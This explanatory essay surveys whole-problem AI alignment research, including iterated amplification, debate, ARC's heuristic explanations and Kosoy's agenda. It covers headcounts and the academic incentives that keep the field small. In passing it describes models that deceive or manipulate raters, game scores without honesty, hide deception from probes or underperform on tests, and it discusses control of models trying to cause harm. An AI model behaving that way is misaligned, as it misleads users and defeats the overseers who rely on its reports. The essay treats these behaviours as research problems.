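# Why few researchers work on whole-problem approaches to AI alignment

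## What a whole-problem approach to alignment is

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what the people running them want. Its researchers work at AI companies, universities and non-profit institutes, and they disagree about how much "alignment" covers. One widely used definition comes from Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do".

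This definition of alignment covers motive but not competence. Suppose an assistant buys apples for H because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. Christiano counts that assistant as aligned because it was trying to get H what H wanted. Teaching it more about H would make it more useful but not more aligned. He also admits that the definition is extremely imprecise. Nobody has settled what "trying" means for a neural network, or how to define "what H wants" precisely enough to build on.

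Developers can partly sidestep those puzzles while models are weak, because people can rate a model's output. This becomes harder as the tasks grow more complex. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call tasks that are too hard for people to judge "beyond human scale", and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. No single person can do these jobs or reliably judge an AI that does them. Developers then tend to use a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. User satisfaction is a decent proxy for benefit to society, but a system capable enough to maximise it may deceive users or manipulate them into giving high ratings. So a method that works on today's models could fail on stronger ones, and the people checking might not notice the failure.

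Researchers approach AI alignment in two broad ways. In a *whole-problem paradigm*, they propose a route to AI that stays aligned however capable it becomes, and draw their sub-questions from that route. In a *narrow agenda*, they study one technical question, usually about something they can measure in current models, and don't claim that answering it would solve alignment by itself.

People often confuse whole-problem work with *conceptual work*, which is research that mainly produces definitions, arguments, theorems or problem statements rather than experimental results. Whole-problem approaches usually need a lot of conceptual work because nobody can run experiments on an AI that doesn't exist yet. But some also include experiments, and researchers can do conceptual work on narrow questions.

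### Iterated amplification, step by step

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is Christiano's own proposal. Chi Nguyen (2020) wrote in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* that many people considered it the most complete agenda in AI safety, although people outside the programme were often confused about it. In the basic loop, a person answers a hard question with help from a model, developers train a new model to imitate the person and the helper together, and the person then uses the new model as the helper.

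One example question in the 2018 paper is which of two designs for a public transport system would cost less overall. At the start the model is untrained and its answers are noise, so the person answering the question ignores it and works alone for perhaps an hour. The developers collect many such questions and answers and train a model to predict the answers. This first model imitates one human work session.

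Now the person gets the question again and may call the first model four times. The person asks it about construction costs, maintenance costs over the years, non-financial harms such as disruption and damage to the landscape, and how to weigh costs today against costs in twenty years. Each call returns roughly what the person would have produced in an hour on that piece. The person reads the four replies and writes an overall answer. The developers then train a second model to give that overall answer without the subquestions, so it imitates five sessions of work, the person's own and the four that the first model imitated.

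In the next round, each of the four calls goes to the second model, so the reply on construction costs is equivalent to five sessions of work, one to split up the question and four to handle the pieces. The number of sessions behind each reply grows quickly with further rounds.

| Model | What it learns to imitate | Human sessions |
|---|---|---|
| First | The person alone | 1 |
| Second | The person with four calls to the first model | 1 + 4 × 1 = 5 |
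| Third | The person with four calls to the second model | 1 + 4 × 5 = 21 |
| Fourth | The person with four calls to the third model | 1 + 4 × 21 = 85 |

In general, the *n*th model imitates a tree of (4ⁿ − 1)/3 sessions. The eleventh would imitate about 1.4 million sessions, which at an hour each is roughly 700 years of full-time work. Nobody has to do all that work, because in every round the person still does one session per training question, with four calls to a model that already exists. The human labour per round therefore stays about the same while the tree roughly quadruples.

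Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), compares it to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero has a network that suggests moves and a search procedure that calls the network many times to find better ones. Training teaches the network to predict what the search would pick, which makes the next search stronger. In amplification, a person takes the place of the search. The main difference is that transport planning has no built-in score, as Go does. Christiano and colleagues explain that the goal is specified only by how the person splits up questions and combines the answers, including any value judgements. The model is supposed to learn the goal and the skill at the same time.

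Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. They replaced the person with a hard-coded algorithm that split each problem, and trained a second model to predict the splits so they could consult the algorithm less. The system learned the tasks almost as fast as one trained directly on the right answers. It consulted the splitting algorithm between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, whereas direct training took tens of millions of labelled examples, but it needed about twice the computation per question. These results are decent evidence that the loop can be stable and need little expert time. Christiano and colleagues say themselves that the experiments don't show whether people can split up messy real problems. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the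 work, described the idea as being in its very early stages.

The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the first model does what the person would do. A person working with four copies of it then has four faithful assistants, so the group should pursue the person's goals. A model that faithfully copies the group should pursue the same goals, and the argument repeats for each later model. No supervisor has to oversee a system far more capable than itself, because the supervisor is always a person plus several copies of the current model, and that team only has to be a bit better than one copy alone.

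For this to work, at least three things have to be true.

The first is that tasks can be split into smaller ones. In OpenAI's example, a person splits the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and the ways those attacks might interact. Any single round needs only a weak version of this claim. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one copy, there is something to train on. Reaching arbitrarily high capability requires a much stronger claim. Cotra's version is that, above some threshold of general ability, a person with unlimited time, memory and equally able helpers could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. Some actual people must also be above that threshold.

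The second assumption is that training produces a model that acts as the group would have, without picking up some other aim. This is awkward because the trained model discards the decomposition. Christiano and colleagues point out that it may solve the task in a totally different way from the person. They count this as a strength, since solving a problem whole is often far more efficient than splitting it up. But it also means that the person, who can read every step of the tree, can't read the steps inside the model that replaces it.

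Finally, errors must not compound. If each session has an independent 1% chance of a mistake, a tree of 85 sessions has only about a 43% chance of containing none. Real trees can tolerate some mistakes, since a person can ask the same thing twice or notice that two replies conflict. In the toy experiments, the splitting algorithm could return a question mark when its sub-answers didn't fit together. Even so, accuracy on one task fell slightly with each extra level of depth, because an answer at one level depended on several correct answers from the level below.

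### Four other routes

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Like amplification, it is a form of *scalable oversight*, which means supervising AI whose work people can't check unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, usually a person, and training rewards whichever one convinces the judge. The method assumes that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one, because an opponent can point to the flaw in the false one. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debate is closely related to amplification. In both, AI systems help a person through a chain of subquestions. In amplification an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, while in debate a debater with a side to defend answers it. If debate succeeded, it would produce trustworthy verdicts on questions the judge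 couldn't settle alone, and developers could train models on those verdicts.

ARC's programme on heuristic explanations starts from a different worry, that developers can only learn how a network behaves by running it. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, they would need about a billion samples to see it once. ARC wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's structure instead. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes the conjecture behind this, the "matching sampling principle", which holds that a method that works from the structure should be able to estimate whatever random sampling can, at least as well. Hilton's team has moved from language models to much simpler networks with random weights to work on the theory, and ARC's *A Mike’s-Eye View of ARC’s Research* credits the principle with turning a broad hope into many concrete technical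 problems. Success would give developers advance warning of the inputs that make a model misbehave. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, it should also allow automated alignment methods with worst-case guarantees.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is the most mathematical of these. Kosoy wants a theory of intelligent agents broad enough to cover both humans and the AIs people want. It would define exactly what it means for two agents to be aligned, replacing the vague words in Christiano's definition with mathematics, and show how to translate one agent's concepts into another's. Much of the work so far concerns infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses never include a fully accurate description of the world, as is true of any real agent. The finished product would be a formal list of conditions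 on a training process, with a proof that any process meeting them produces an AI that is aligned in the sense the theory defines.

John Wentworth and others who study natural abstractions ask whether different minds end up with the same concepts. A person and an AI might both find "tree" a useful category because of how the world is arranged, however their brains or circuits differ. If that holds for the concepts that matter, and researchers have a theory of when a concept in one mind translates into a concept in another, then people could look inside an AI and find its version of "what the user values". Arb Research describe the intended result as retargeting the AI's search. Engineers would find the part of the system that works like a goal and connect it to the AI's existing representation of the user's values.

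Learning-theoretic work and natural abstractions overlap with *agent foundations*, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents, goals and optimisation are. Some people in agent foundations have no full route to alignment in mind and are trying to find out what any route would require, and which routes are impossible.

### A narrow agenda for comparison

Work on deception probes is a contrasting example. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it computes, as input. Researchers get a current model to lie in some conversations and be honest in others, record the activations in both, and fit the probe to tell them apart. Then they test it on conversations it hasn't seen and report how often it was right. Benchmarks for this task let teams compare their detectors.

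Arb Research lists practical uses for deception probes, including flagging suspicious behaviour in deployment, auditing models before release, and catching models that deliberately underperform on capability tests. Some problems remain open. A model playing the part of a liar may not be deceiving anyone, and it is hard to tell a strategic lie from something closer to a reflex. Even so, a researcher can get a result on an existing model and write it up without any view on how to align an AI much smarter than people. The result doesn't establish that the same probe would work on that AI, which might represent deception differently or learn to hide it. Researchers working within a whole-problem paradigm have to deal with that gap from the start, which is a large part of why they are slower to produce anything measurable.

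### Where the border runs

Probes and Kosoy's theory fall clearly on opposite sides of the distinction, but the work in between is harder to classify. Researchers argued about it publicly in June 2026, after Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett wrote *PSA: Almost nobody is directly working on superintelligent alignment* (2026) to correct an impression that much of the AI safety community works on aligning AI far more capable than people. They counted ARC and some of Google DeepMind's work on agent foundations and debate as direct work. They classified most of the rest, including capability evaluations and work on understanding misalignment, as indirect. Neither author works on alignment, and they took no position on whether it was bad that so little of the work was direct.

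Several people who replied objected to where the line was drawn. One thought it a "definitional stretch" to deny that incremental work is alignment work, since techniques for supervising current models and for understanding how they generalise will probably still matter for stronger ones. Another asked why ARC's ambitious and speculative attempt to understand networks should count when work that builds on existing interpretability methods didn't. These complaints seem fair, because narrow results can easily become parts of a full solution. For example, amplification's second assumption is that each new model faithfully imitates the group that trained it. A good deception probe would be one way to check this, even if the people who built it had never thought about amplification.

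Some approaches on the list may also not belong there. A commenter under the PSA post argued that debate should be left off because it is a way of generating rewards, and good rewards aren't enough for alignment without dubious assumptions or some further technique. Suppose debate always gives the higher score to the honest answer. A model could learn to answer honestly because it aims to be honest, or because it aims at high scores and honesty earns them. Both models would behave identically while they were being scored, so their scores couldn't tell us which was which. But they might behave very differently once the second found a way to get high scores without being honest. Much the same applies to amplification, which Christiano and colleagues also presented as a way to build up a training signal, and which assumes this problem away by assuming faithful imitation.

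The more useful test of a whole-problem approach is where its research questions come from, since requiring a complete solution would probably leave the category empty. Kosoy picks problems because a theory of aligned agents needs them solved, and ARC studies toy networks with random weights because its plan for large ones depends on that work. Someone improving a deception probe picks problems because current detectors get them wrong. Another commenter on the same post drew a related distinction between techniques meant to hold at any level of capability and techniques meant only for the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. Only the former are whole-problem approaches in the strict sense, though the latter might well be enough.

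### Why there might be so few people

Whole-problem paradigms are small, often with a handful of researchers each, and people in the field have proposed several causes. Academic publishing and hiring reward finished, measurable results, which these programmes seldom produce within the length of a PhD or a first job. Their progress is often illegible, meaning that outsiders can't easily recognise it or compare it with other work, so funders and newcomers have little basis for judging it. Many programmes depend on an *originator*, the person who conceived the idea and still understands it most fully, and others find it hard to continue the work without that person. Conceptual research is hard to learn from written documents, and the few researchers who could teach it in person can each take on only a few students. The rival explanation is that many capable researchers have considered these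 programmes and decided that other work would do more good.

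## How many people work on these approaches

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that technical AI safety had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in 2025, up from 300 in 2022. Another 500 or so FTEs went to non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Whole-problem paradigms probably account for a few percent of the technical total, but that share depends a lot on how you count.

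### Counting by organisation

The estimate covers 70 technical organisations, 67 of them still active. The number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each is an intuitive guess, made after checking its team page, LinkedIn and publications. The guesses for the active organisations add up to 604 FTEs.

Commenters found some likely errors. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list has 30. The author had tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety, and agreed that this could miss many people at the big companies who work on it some of the time. Another commenter noticed that the estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 the author estimated that the field had under 50 people in 2016, but the new version puts it at over 100. The commenter calculated that if the latest figure needs a similar correction, the true number is 50–100% higher,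 or between 900 and 1,200.

I̶n̶ part, this pattern comes from a change in the model.

The old version modelled each organisation as growing steadily from one person, while the new one gives every organisation its present staff for its whole history, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the past figures but doesn't affect the present one. The new version also adds organisations that the old list lacked, and others are presumably still missing, so 600 is probably too low, though it's hard to say by how much.

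The same list gives a first rough count of people doing whole-problem work. It has eight FTEs at active organisations in the agent foundations category: five at Dovetail Research, two at CORAL (Kosoy's group) and one at Orthogonal. ARC has four more, which brings the total to 12, or 2% of the field. The list also has ten FTEs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, but marks its technical work as closed in 2024. MIRI now works on policy. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) lists MIRI's agent foundations programme as inactive and notes that some of the team still work on alignment elsewhere.

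The figure of 12 leaves people out, because each organisation gets only one category. All 30 of Google DeepMind's FTEs count as "miscellaneous", although some of them work on debate, and all 40 of Anthropic's count as interpretability. The figure also leaves out Wentworth, who has no row in the table.

### Counting by research programme

Arb Research avoid this problem by counting research agendas instead of employers. Their 2025 survey covers about 70 agendas and gives an FTE estimate for most of them. The table compares some of these estimates with those in the 2024 edition where the categories roughly match.

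| Research agenda | FTEs, 2024 edition | FTEs, 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 3 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | No matching entry | 5–10 |
| Scientist AI | No separate entry | 1–10 |
| Debate | Unknown | No estimate |
| Lie and deception detectors | 1–10 (includes some other work) | 10–50 |
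| Sparse coding | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Iterative alignment | 1,000+ | Over 500 |

Researchers on asymptotic guarantees try to prove that a safety method would work in the limit, given enough good human data, training time and network capacity. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed Scientist AI, a system that would model the world without pursuing goals of its own. People could use it to check the actions that a more dangerous AI proposes, and eventually to help build safer agents.

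The last two rows are narrow agendas. Sparse coding is an interpretability technique that breaks a network's activations into separate features, each ideally matching a concept a person would recognise. Iterative alignment is the ordinary work of adjusting a model by optimising its outputs, and the teams that do it at AI companies also turn the raw model into a product.

The first five rows for 2025 add up to between 11 and 43 FTEs. Sparse coding, a single interpretability technique, has more than that. Arb Research estimated that another 100–200 FTEs work on reverse-engineering networks more generally.

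Iterated amplification has no entry in the 2025 edition. The 2024 edition has a short note on splitting up tasks, with no headcount. Debate has an entry but no headcount, and some of the people working on it are probably in the entry for asymptotic guarantees. That entry includes Geoffrey Irving and Benjamin Hilton of the UK AI Security Institute, and one of its outputs is a sketch of a safety case based on debate.

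### Why the ranges are so wide

A range of 1–10 could mean one researcher or a decent-sized team. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. It is also hard to say who belongs to an agenda, which the survey's *Methodology* page describes as an abstraction that covers several papers and organisations, held together by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". It is easy to miscount someone who spends two days a week on natural abstractions and three on something else.

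For the smallest programmes, the listed names help narrow the headcount estimates. The learning-theoretic entry lists three people and estimates three FTEs. The entry for heuristic explanations lists five people, and the organisation list has four FTEs at ARC, so the true figure is probably near the middle of the range. The natural abstractions entry also lists five people. These lists give only "some names", and some of the people may be part-time, but they make it unlikely that a large group works on any of these programmes.

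The wide ranges also limit what anyone can learn by comparing the two editions. The number of people working on heuristic explanations could have grown from two to nine without leaving its range. Iterative alignment almost certainly didn't lose half its staff in a year, even though its estimate fell by half. Arb Research reorganised their categories between the editions, and in 2025 they listed synthetic training data (50–150 FTEs) and data quality (20–50), among others, separately. They also qualified the figure of over 500 with "in some sense".

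The rise in sparse coding is more believable, since the two editions describe it in nearly the same words. Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in many other ways. Arb Research describe it as a new agenda that quickly produced a stream of work, and they estimate that 10–50 FTEs already work on it. The learning-theoretic agenda had three FTEs in both years.

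### Why the two counts don't add up

The low ends of all the estimates in the 2025 survey add up to about 1,600 FTEs. This is more than two and a half times the 604 in the organisation list, even though some agendas have no estimate.

Double counting explains part of the gap. *Methodology* says that people and work can appear in several places. For example, the safety case sketch based on debate appears under three headings. An interpretability researcher might count towards sparse coding, reverse engineering and deception detection, so the sum is not a count of distinct people. The same applies to the total of 11 to 43 for the five small programmes, though they probably overlap less.

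The other big difference is how the two lists treat AI companies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, 90 in all. Arb Research's figure for iterative alignment includes the post-training teams at most of the labs, which is how one agenda can be nearly as large as the whole field on the other list. Whether those teams do safety research or product development is partly a matter of judgment. They try to make models behave well, but companies would need most of them even if nobody worried about superintelligence.

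More importantly, the surveys probably undercount whole-problem work by more than they undercount narrow agendas. Arb Research say that they try to include early-stage and illegible research but generally fail, and "mostly capture legible work on legible problems", by which they mean problems that somebody could already write a paper about. The 2024 edition left out anything without a manifesto. Both editions are likely to miss a researcher who has spent a year trying to work out what the right question is and has published nothing. Sparse coding has far fewer people like that, since its researchers can usually publish an experiment.

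Only a very large error would change the overall picture, though. Even if the true number for the five programmes were twice the high estimate, or 86, it would still be below the low estimate for reverse engineering.

### The argument over "almost nobody"

The June 2026 argument described earlier was partly about these numbers. A conversation prompted Nguyen and Barnett to write *PSA*, a very quick post they published on 12 June under the title "Almost nobody is working on alignment". They later added "directly" and "superintelligent" to the title and said the original had been unnecessarily provocative.

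Nguyen and Barnett's list had only ARC, parts of Google DeepMind, "probably" an organisation called Sequent, which had been announced the day before, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. The final entry was two question marks. In their correction, they didn't change the list, but said they didn't have strong opinions on exactly where to draw the line.

*PSA* gives no headcounts. The organisation list has four full-time equivalents at ARC and 30 at Google DeepMind, only some of whom would qualify. A total is impossible to give without numbers for Sequent or the scattered researchers, but a few dozen seems more likely than a few hundred.

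One commenter replied that a few hundred people were doing research they would classify as "direct alignment work", which was fewer than readers might think but "still far from 'almost nobody'". The commenter included work on methods for supervising models, how honesty and reward hacking generalise, interpretability, and testing models for bad behaviour. This is a personal estimate, and the commenter gave no list to support it, but it is plausible given the other counts. In both surveys, the field was growing by about 20% a year. At that rate, it would have grown from 600 FTEs to around 700 by mid-2026, and a few hundred would be a third or a half of the total.

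The commenter agreed with Nguyen and Barnett that incremental improvements had received much more investment than "indefinitely scalable methods", meaning methods that should keep working however capable AI becomes. The commenter didn't estimate how many people work on such methods. So the two sides gave very different totals mainly because they disagreed about whether to count work on current models.

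The choice of words reflects a disagreement about whether lessons from current models will carry over to future ones. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that training on human ratings works pretty well now but probably won't scale to superhuman models. Someone who accepts this and doubts that the lessons will carry over has good reason to leave out most of the few hundred researchers, but expecting the lessons to carry over is a good reason to count them.

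| What counts | Rough number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The five small programmes, without asymptotic guarantees | 6–33 FTEs | Sum of estimates by Arb Research, 2025 |
| All five small programmes | 11–43 FTEs | Same |
| Those five plus guaranteed-safe AI | 21–143 FTEs | Same |
| Direct alignment work, including work on current models | A few hundred people | Reply to *PSA*, 2026 |
| All technical AI safety | About 600 FTEs | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

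The first row is for readers who want only methods meant to hold at any level of capability. Another commenter on the post said that debate clearly isn't such a method, and much of the work on asymptotic guarantees is about debate. Dropping the whole asymptotic guarantees entry is a bit crude, since some of its proofs might apply to other methods.

Guaranteed-safe AI is a borderline agenda that makes a much bigger difference, because including it more than triples the high estimate. Its researchers want AI systems to produce outputs, such as code or control systems, that come with a quantitative guarantee of meeting a formal safety specification. Some hope to use this to build a gatekeeper that lets only provably safe actions through from a dangerous AI. This is a route to safety with its own sub-questions, so there is a good case for including it. But a gatekeeper restricts what an AI can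 do without changing what it is trying to do, so on Christiano's definition the AI behind it could still be misaligned. Arb Research estimated that 10–100 FTEs work on the agenda. Some of them may already be counted in the Scientist AI row, since Arb's entry for the agenda names LawZero, Bengio's organisation.

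## What academic publishing and hiring reward

A doctoral student in computer science has roughly five years to produce work that will lead to a job. Of two students who worry about AI far more capable than people, one might try to build a better deception probe, while the other might join a programme like Kosoy's and look for a definition that its theory needs.

The student with the probe can train it on an existing model and compare it with a *baseline*, usually the best published detector. If the probe does worse, the student can change the training data and try again the next week. The student looking for a definition may need two years to find out whether it works, and it may well not. Only the student with the probe can count on having something to submit, even though both may be equally talented and the definition may matter more.

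### From thesis topic to job offer

Acceptance at a conference involves a lot of luck, which favours people with many papers. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted 5,290 of the 21,575 submissions to its main track in 2025, or 24.5%, according to its *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2025). On the crude assumption that every submission independently has this chance, someone who submits six papers during a PhD has an 81% chance of at least one acceptance. Someone with a single long project has a 25% chance at the first attempt and 57% after three. Each attempt also takes months. For example, the alignment track at the 2026 conference of AAAI, a large AI society, had a full-paper deadline of 1 August 2025 and gave final decisions on 8 November.

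Good papers beat these odds, and authors can improve a paper between attempts. But conceptual papers probably start with worse odds, because they are harder to review. When a paper reports an experiment with a baseline, even a hurried reviewer can check whether the new method beat the old one in a fair test. To judge a new definition of what it means for two agents to be aligned, a reviewer has to know which earlier definitions failed and why, and few of the 20,518 people who reviewed for NeurIPS in 2025 would know that. *An Alignment Journal*, a plan for a specialist journal, argues that machine-learning conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities and rely on reviewers who are rushed and weakly motivated. Its organisers were proposing a rival venue, so they aren't neutral, but the complaint is plausible.

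Researchers also need others to cite their papers. Arb Research counted three FTEs on the learning-theoretic agenda and 50–100 on sparse coding, so a sparse coding paper typically has many more readers who might build on it. Hiring committees who can't judge the work themselves tend to look at how many papers a candidate has published, where they appeared and how often they are cited. A multi-year conceptual project does badly on all three. Jobs outside universities can have similar requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026), the fellowship lasts under five months, and OpenAI prefers empirical work and expects fellows to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by the end.

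The biggest loss probably comes when students choose a topic. They can see what gets published and who gets hired, and most will avoid a topic that looks bad for their careers. The papers they would have written are never submitted, so this effect is hard to measure. Evidence on the later steps is also limited. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* points out that peer review has had little causal study in any field, and the argument about hiring in alignment rests mostly on how academic careers work in general.

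Academic incentives can't directly explain why ARC and CORAL are so small, because both are non-profits where nobody needs tenure. Those incentives could still matter indirectly, by shaping the skills and interests of potential applicants.

### What the main conferences accept

A 2026 classification covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. It stops before NeurIPS 2026. A language model read each title and abstract and put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, under AI safety. The safety share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701 papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979). The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics, including these:

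| Topic | Accepted papers, 2019–2026 | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |

These conferences publish plenty of safety research, but they have published about 24 interpretability papers for every one on agent foundations. Scalable oversight is better represented than agent foundations, although many of those papers offer no route to aligning an arbitrarily capable system.

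These counts don't show why agent foundations papers are so rare, because they include only accepted papers. If researchers submitted about 100 agent foundations papers over these years, the 27 accepted papers reflect an acceptance rate of about 27%, which is normal for these conferences, and the shortage exists because few people write such papers. If researchers submitted 500, reviewers rejected about 95% of them, and those rejections caused at least part of the shortage.

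One comparison slightly favours the first possibility. Agent foundations organisations had eight of the 604 FTEs (1.3%) in the 2025 count of technical safety staff, and the topic accounts for 1.2% of safety papers. If reviewers were much harsher on this work, its share of papers should be lower than its share of people. But this is weak evidence, since the people and the papers come from largely different groups. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable full text had a verified link to a known safety organisation, programme or funder, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. Most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated safety community. They are more likely to have ordinary academic careers, so conference incentives may influence safety research more now than when the field was smaller.

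A low paper count doesn't necessarily mean that an area is neglected, either. Control research studies how to use an AI safely even if it is trying to cause harm, for example by having a weaker trusted model check its actions. It is a fairly prominent part of the field, and both Redwood Research, a non-profit, and the UK AI Security Institute have teams working on it. Yet it has only nine papers in the dataset, compared with 27 for agent foundations. Some control papers may be counted under "monitoring", which has 53, and others have probably come out as preprints, reports or blog posts, which the dataset leaves out. Model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study them, have only five papers. Since an active area of research can have as few as nine papers, the count of 27 doesn't show that agent foundations is neglected. The headcounts are much better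 evidence of that.

### Whether risky research pays

Older sciences have more data on this trade-off. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans studied about 6.5 million biomedical abstracts. They linked two chemicals once both had appeared in the same article, and built a network of these links year by year. They then sorted papers by how much each added to the network. A "repeat" paper contained only known links, a "new" paper linked known chemicals for the first time, and a "jump" paper introduced a chemical that wasn't in the network.

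Between 1983 and 2008, 86% of the links in published articles were repeats. The riskier papers did get more citations when they came out. For 1983–2002, the averages were 8.38 for a repeat paper, 11.00 for a new one and 12.90 for a jump. But a scientist choosing a project also has to consider the chance that it produces no paper. If *p* is the probability of publication, a jump pays as well as a repeat, on average, when

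*p*(jump) × 12.90 = *p*(repeat) × 8.38,

so *p*(jump) has to be at least 0.65 times *p*(repeat). If 80% of repeat projects end in a paper, at least 52% of jumps would have to. For new links the factor is 0.76. Foster and colleagues thought it unlikely that risky projects succeed this often, and concluded that a scientist who wants citations should usually play safe. They couldn't check, because failed projects leave no abstract. Their calculation therefore gives a threshold, and the claim that real projects fall below it is a judgement.

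The calculation also ignores time, which matters a lot for whole-problem work. Suppose a jump takes twice as long as a repeat. To receive as many citations per year, the jump would need 1.3 times the repeat's chance of success, which is impossible if repeats succeed more than about 77% of the time. A conceptual programme that takes four times as long as a probe paper would have to get several times the citations to match its yearly rate.

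Some scientists take risks anyway. Foster and colleagues found that winners of 137 prizes had published a larger share of novel links than typical authors, and suggested that the hope of exceptional recognition explains why scientists take more risks than citations alone would justify. This seems to describe some alignment theorists, who would presumably accept a poor publication record for a small chance of solving the problem.

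The general pattern probably holds for alignment, but the numbers don't. Linking two known chemicals for the first time is a modest kind of novelty, and the result is still a normal paper that most reviewers can assess. Whole-problem work is further from what reviewers know, so the penalty could well be larger. It is also unclear why researchers choose conservative work. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices at Stanford, told Inside Science that observational work from Evans's group hadn't established whether scientists choose conservative experiments because of policy or because it is the rational choice. Likewise, an alignment student who picks deception probes may be responding to the job market, or may think that probes are more useful.

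In UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds*, Evans suggested that funders could support individual scientists rather than specific projects, so that the scientists could spread risk across their own work. An earlier study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009), compared a programme that does roughly this with standard grants for American life scientists. The programme, run by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), appoints researchers for about five years, usually renews them at least once, is lenient at the first review and lets them change direction whenever they like. The standard grant, from the National Institutes of Health, typically lasts three to five years, pays for a specified project and is hard to renew after a failure.

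Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. The comparison group came from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, most of whom still depended on ordinary grants. HHMI doesn't appoint people at random, so they gave more weight to prize winners who resembled the HHMI scientists in traits such as age, past funding and earlier high-impact papers. They also compared each scientist's work before and after appointment.

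HHMI appointment raised a scientist's total output by an estimated 39%, and the number of papers in the most-cited 1% by an estimated 96%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. This is the most convincing sign that they were taking bigger risks, because extra money or prestige should have produced more hits without more flops. But HHMI scientists also had larger research budgets, and weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded, so some of the 96% increase probably came from money and talent.

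These results are hard to apply to a new doctoral student in alignment. HHMI picked people who already had a major independent paper and who went on to publish an average of 29 papers in the five years after appointment. The study supports giving proven scientists more freedom, but it is much weaker evidence on whether to fund an unknown person who might publish nothing for three years.

Feedback is another difference. The economic model behind the study predicts that people explore more when their funder tolerates early failure and they get quick feedback. The study opens with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who explored without a tolerant funder. In 1980, reviewers at the National Institutes of Health told him to drop a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into it anyway, although by his own account his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't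 produced strong data in time. Within four years he had strong evidence that it worked. The reviewers of his renewal wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice, and he later shared a Nobel prize for the work. A funder that tolerates failure, as HHMI does, could spare an alignment theorist that risk, but an experiment that would show after four years whether the theorist was right is much harder to arrange.

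### Publishing alignment theory as mathematics

Universities employ thousands of pure mathematicians who never run an experiment, so academia can support slow, abstract work. Researchers in complexity theory and learning theory judge papers mainly by their theorems and don't expect benchmark results. Some whole-problem researchers have published in those fields.

The theory of debate is one example. In the basic version, a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many smaller claims that all look plausible. At least one must be wrong, but finding it may take far more computation than the honest debater has. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. They proved that an honest debater can win with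 about as much computation as its opponent if the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in those probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. A complexity theorist can check and extend this proof without having any opinion about superintelligence.

Kosoy's work on *regret bounds* is similar. Regret is how much worse a learner does than the best strategy available to it, and a bound limits how quickly regret can grow. In most of learning theory, each hypothesis gives one probability distribution over what will happen. Alexander Appel and Kosoy proved bounds for learners whose hypotheses each allow a whole set of distributions, where an adversary can choose among them at every step. This matters to the learning-theoretic agenda as part of infra-Bayesianism, because such a hypothesis can be true of the world without describing all of it. Other readers can treat it as a result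 about learning under weaker assumptions, and it appeared in 2025 at COLT, the main learning theory conference.

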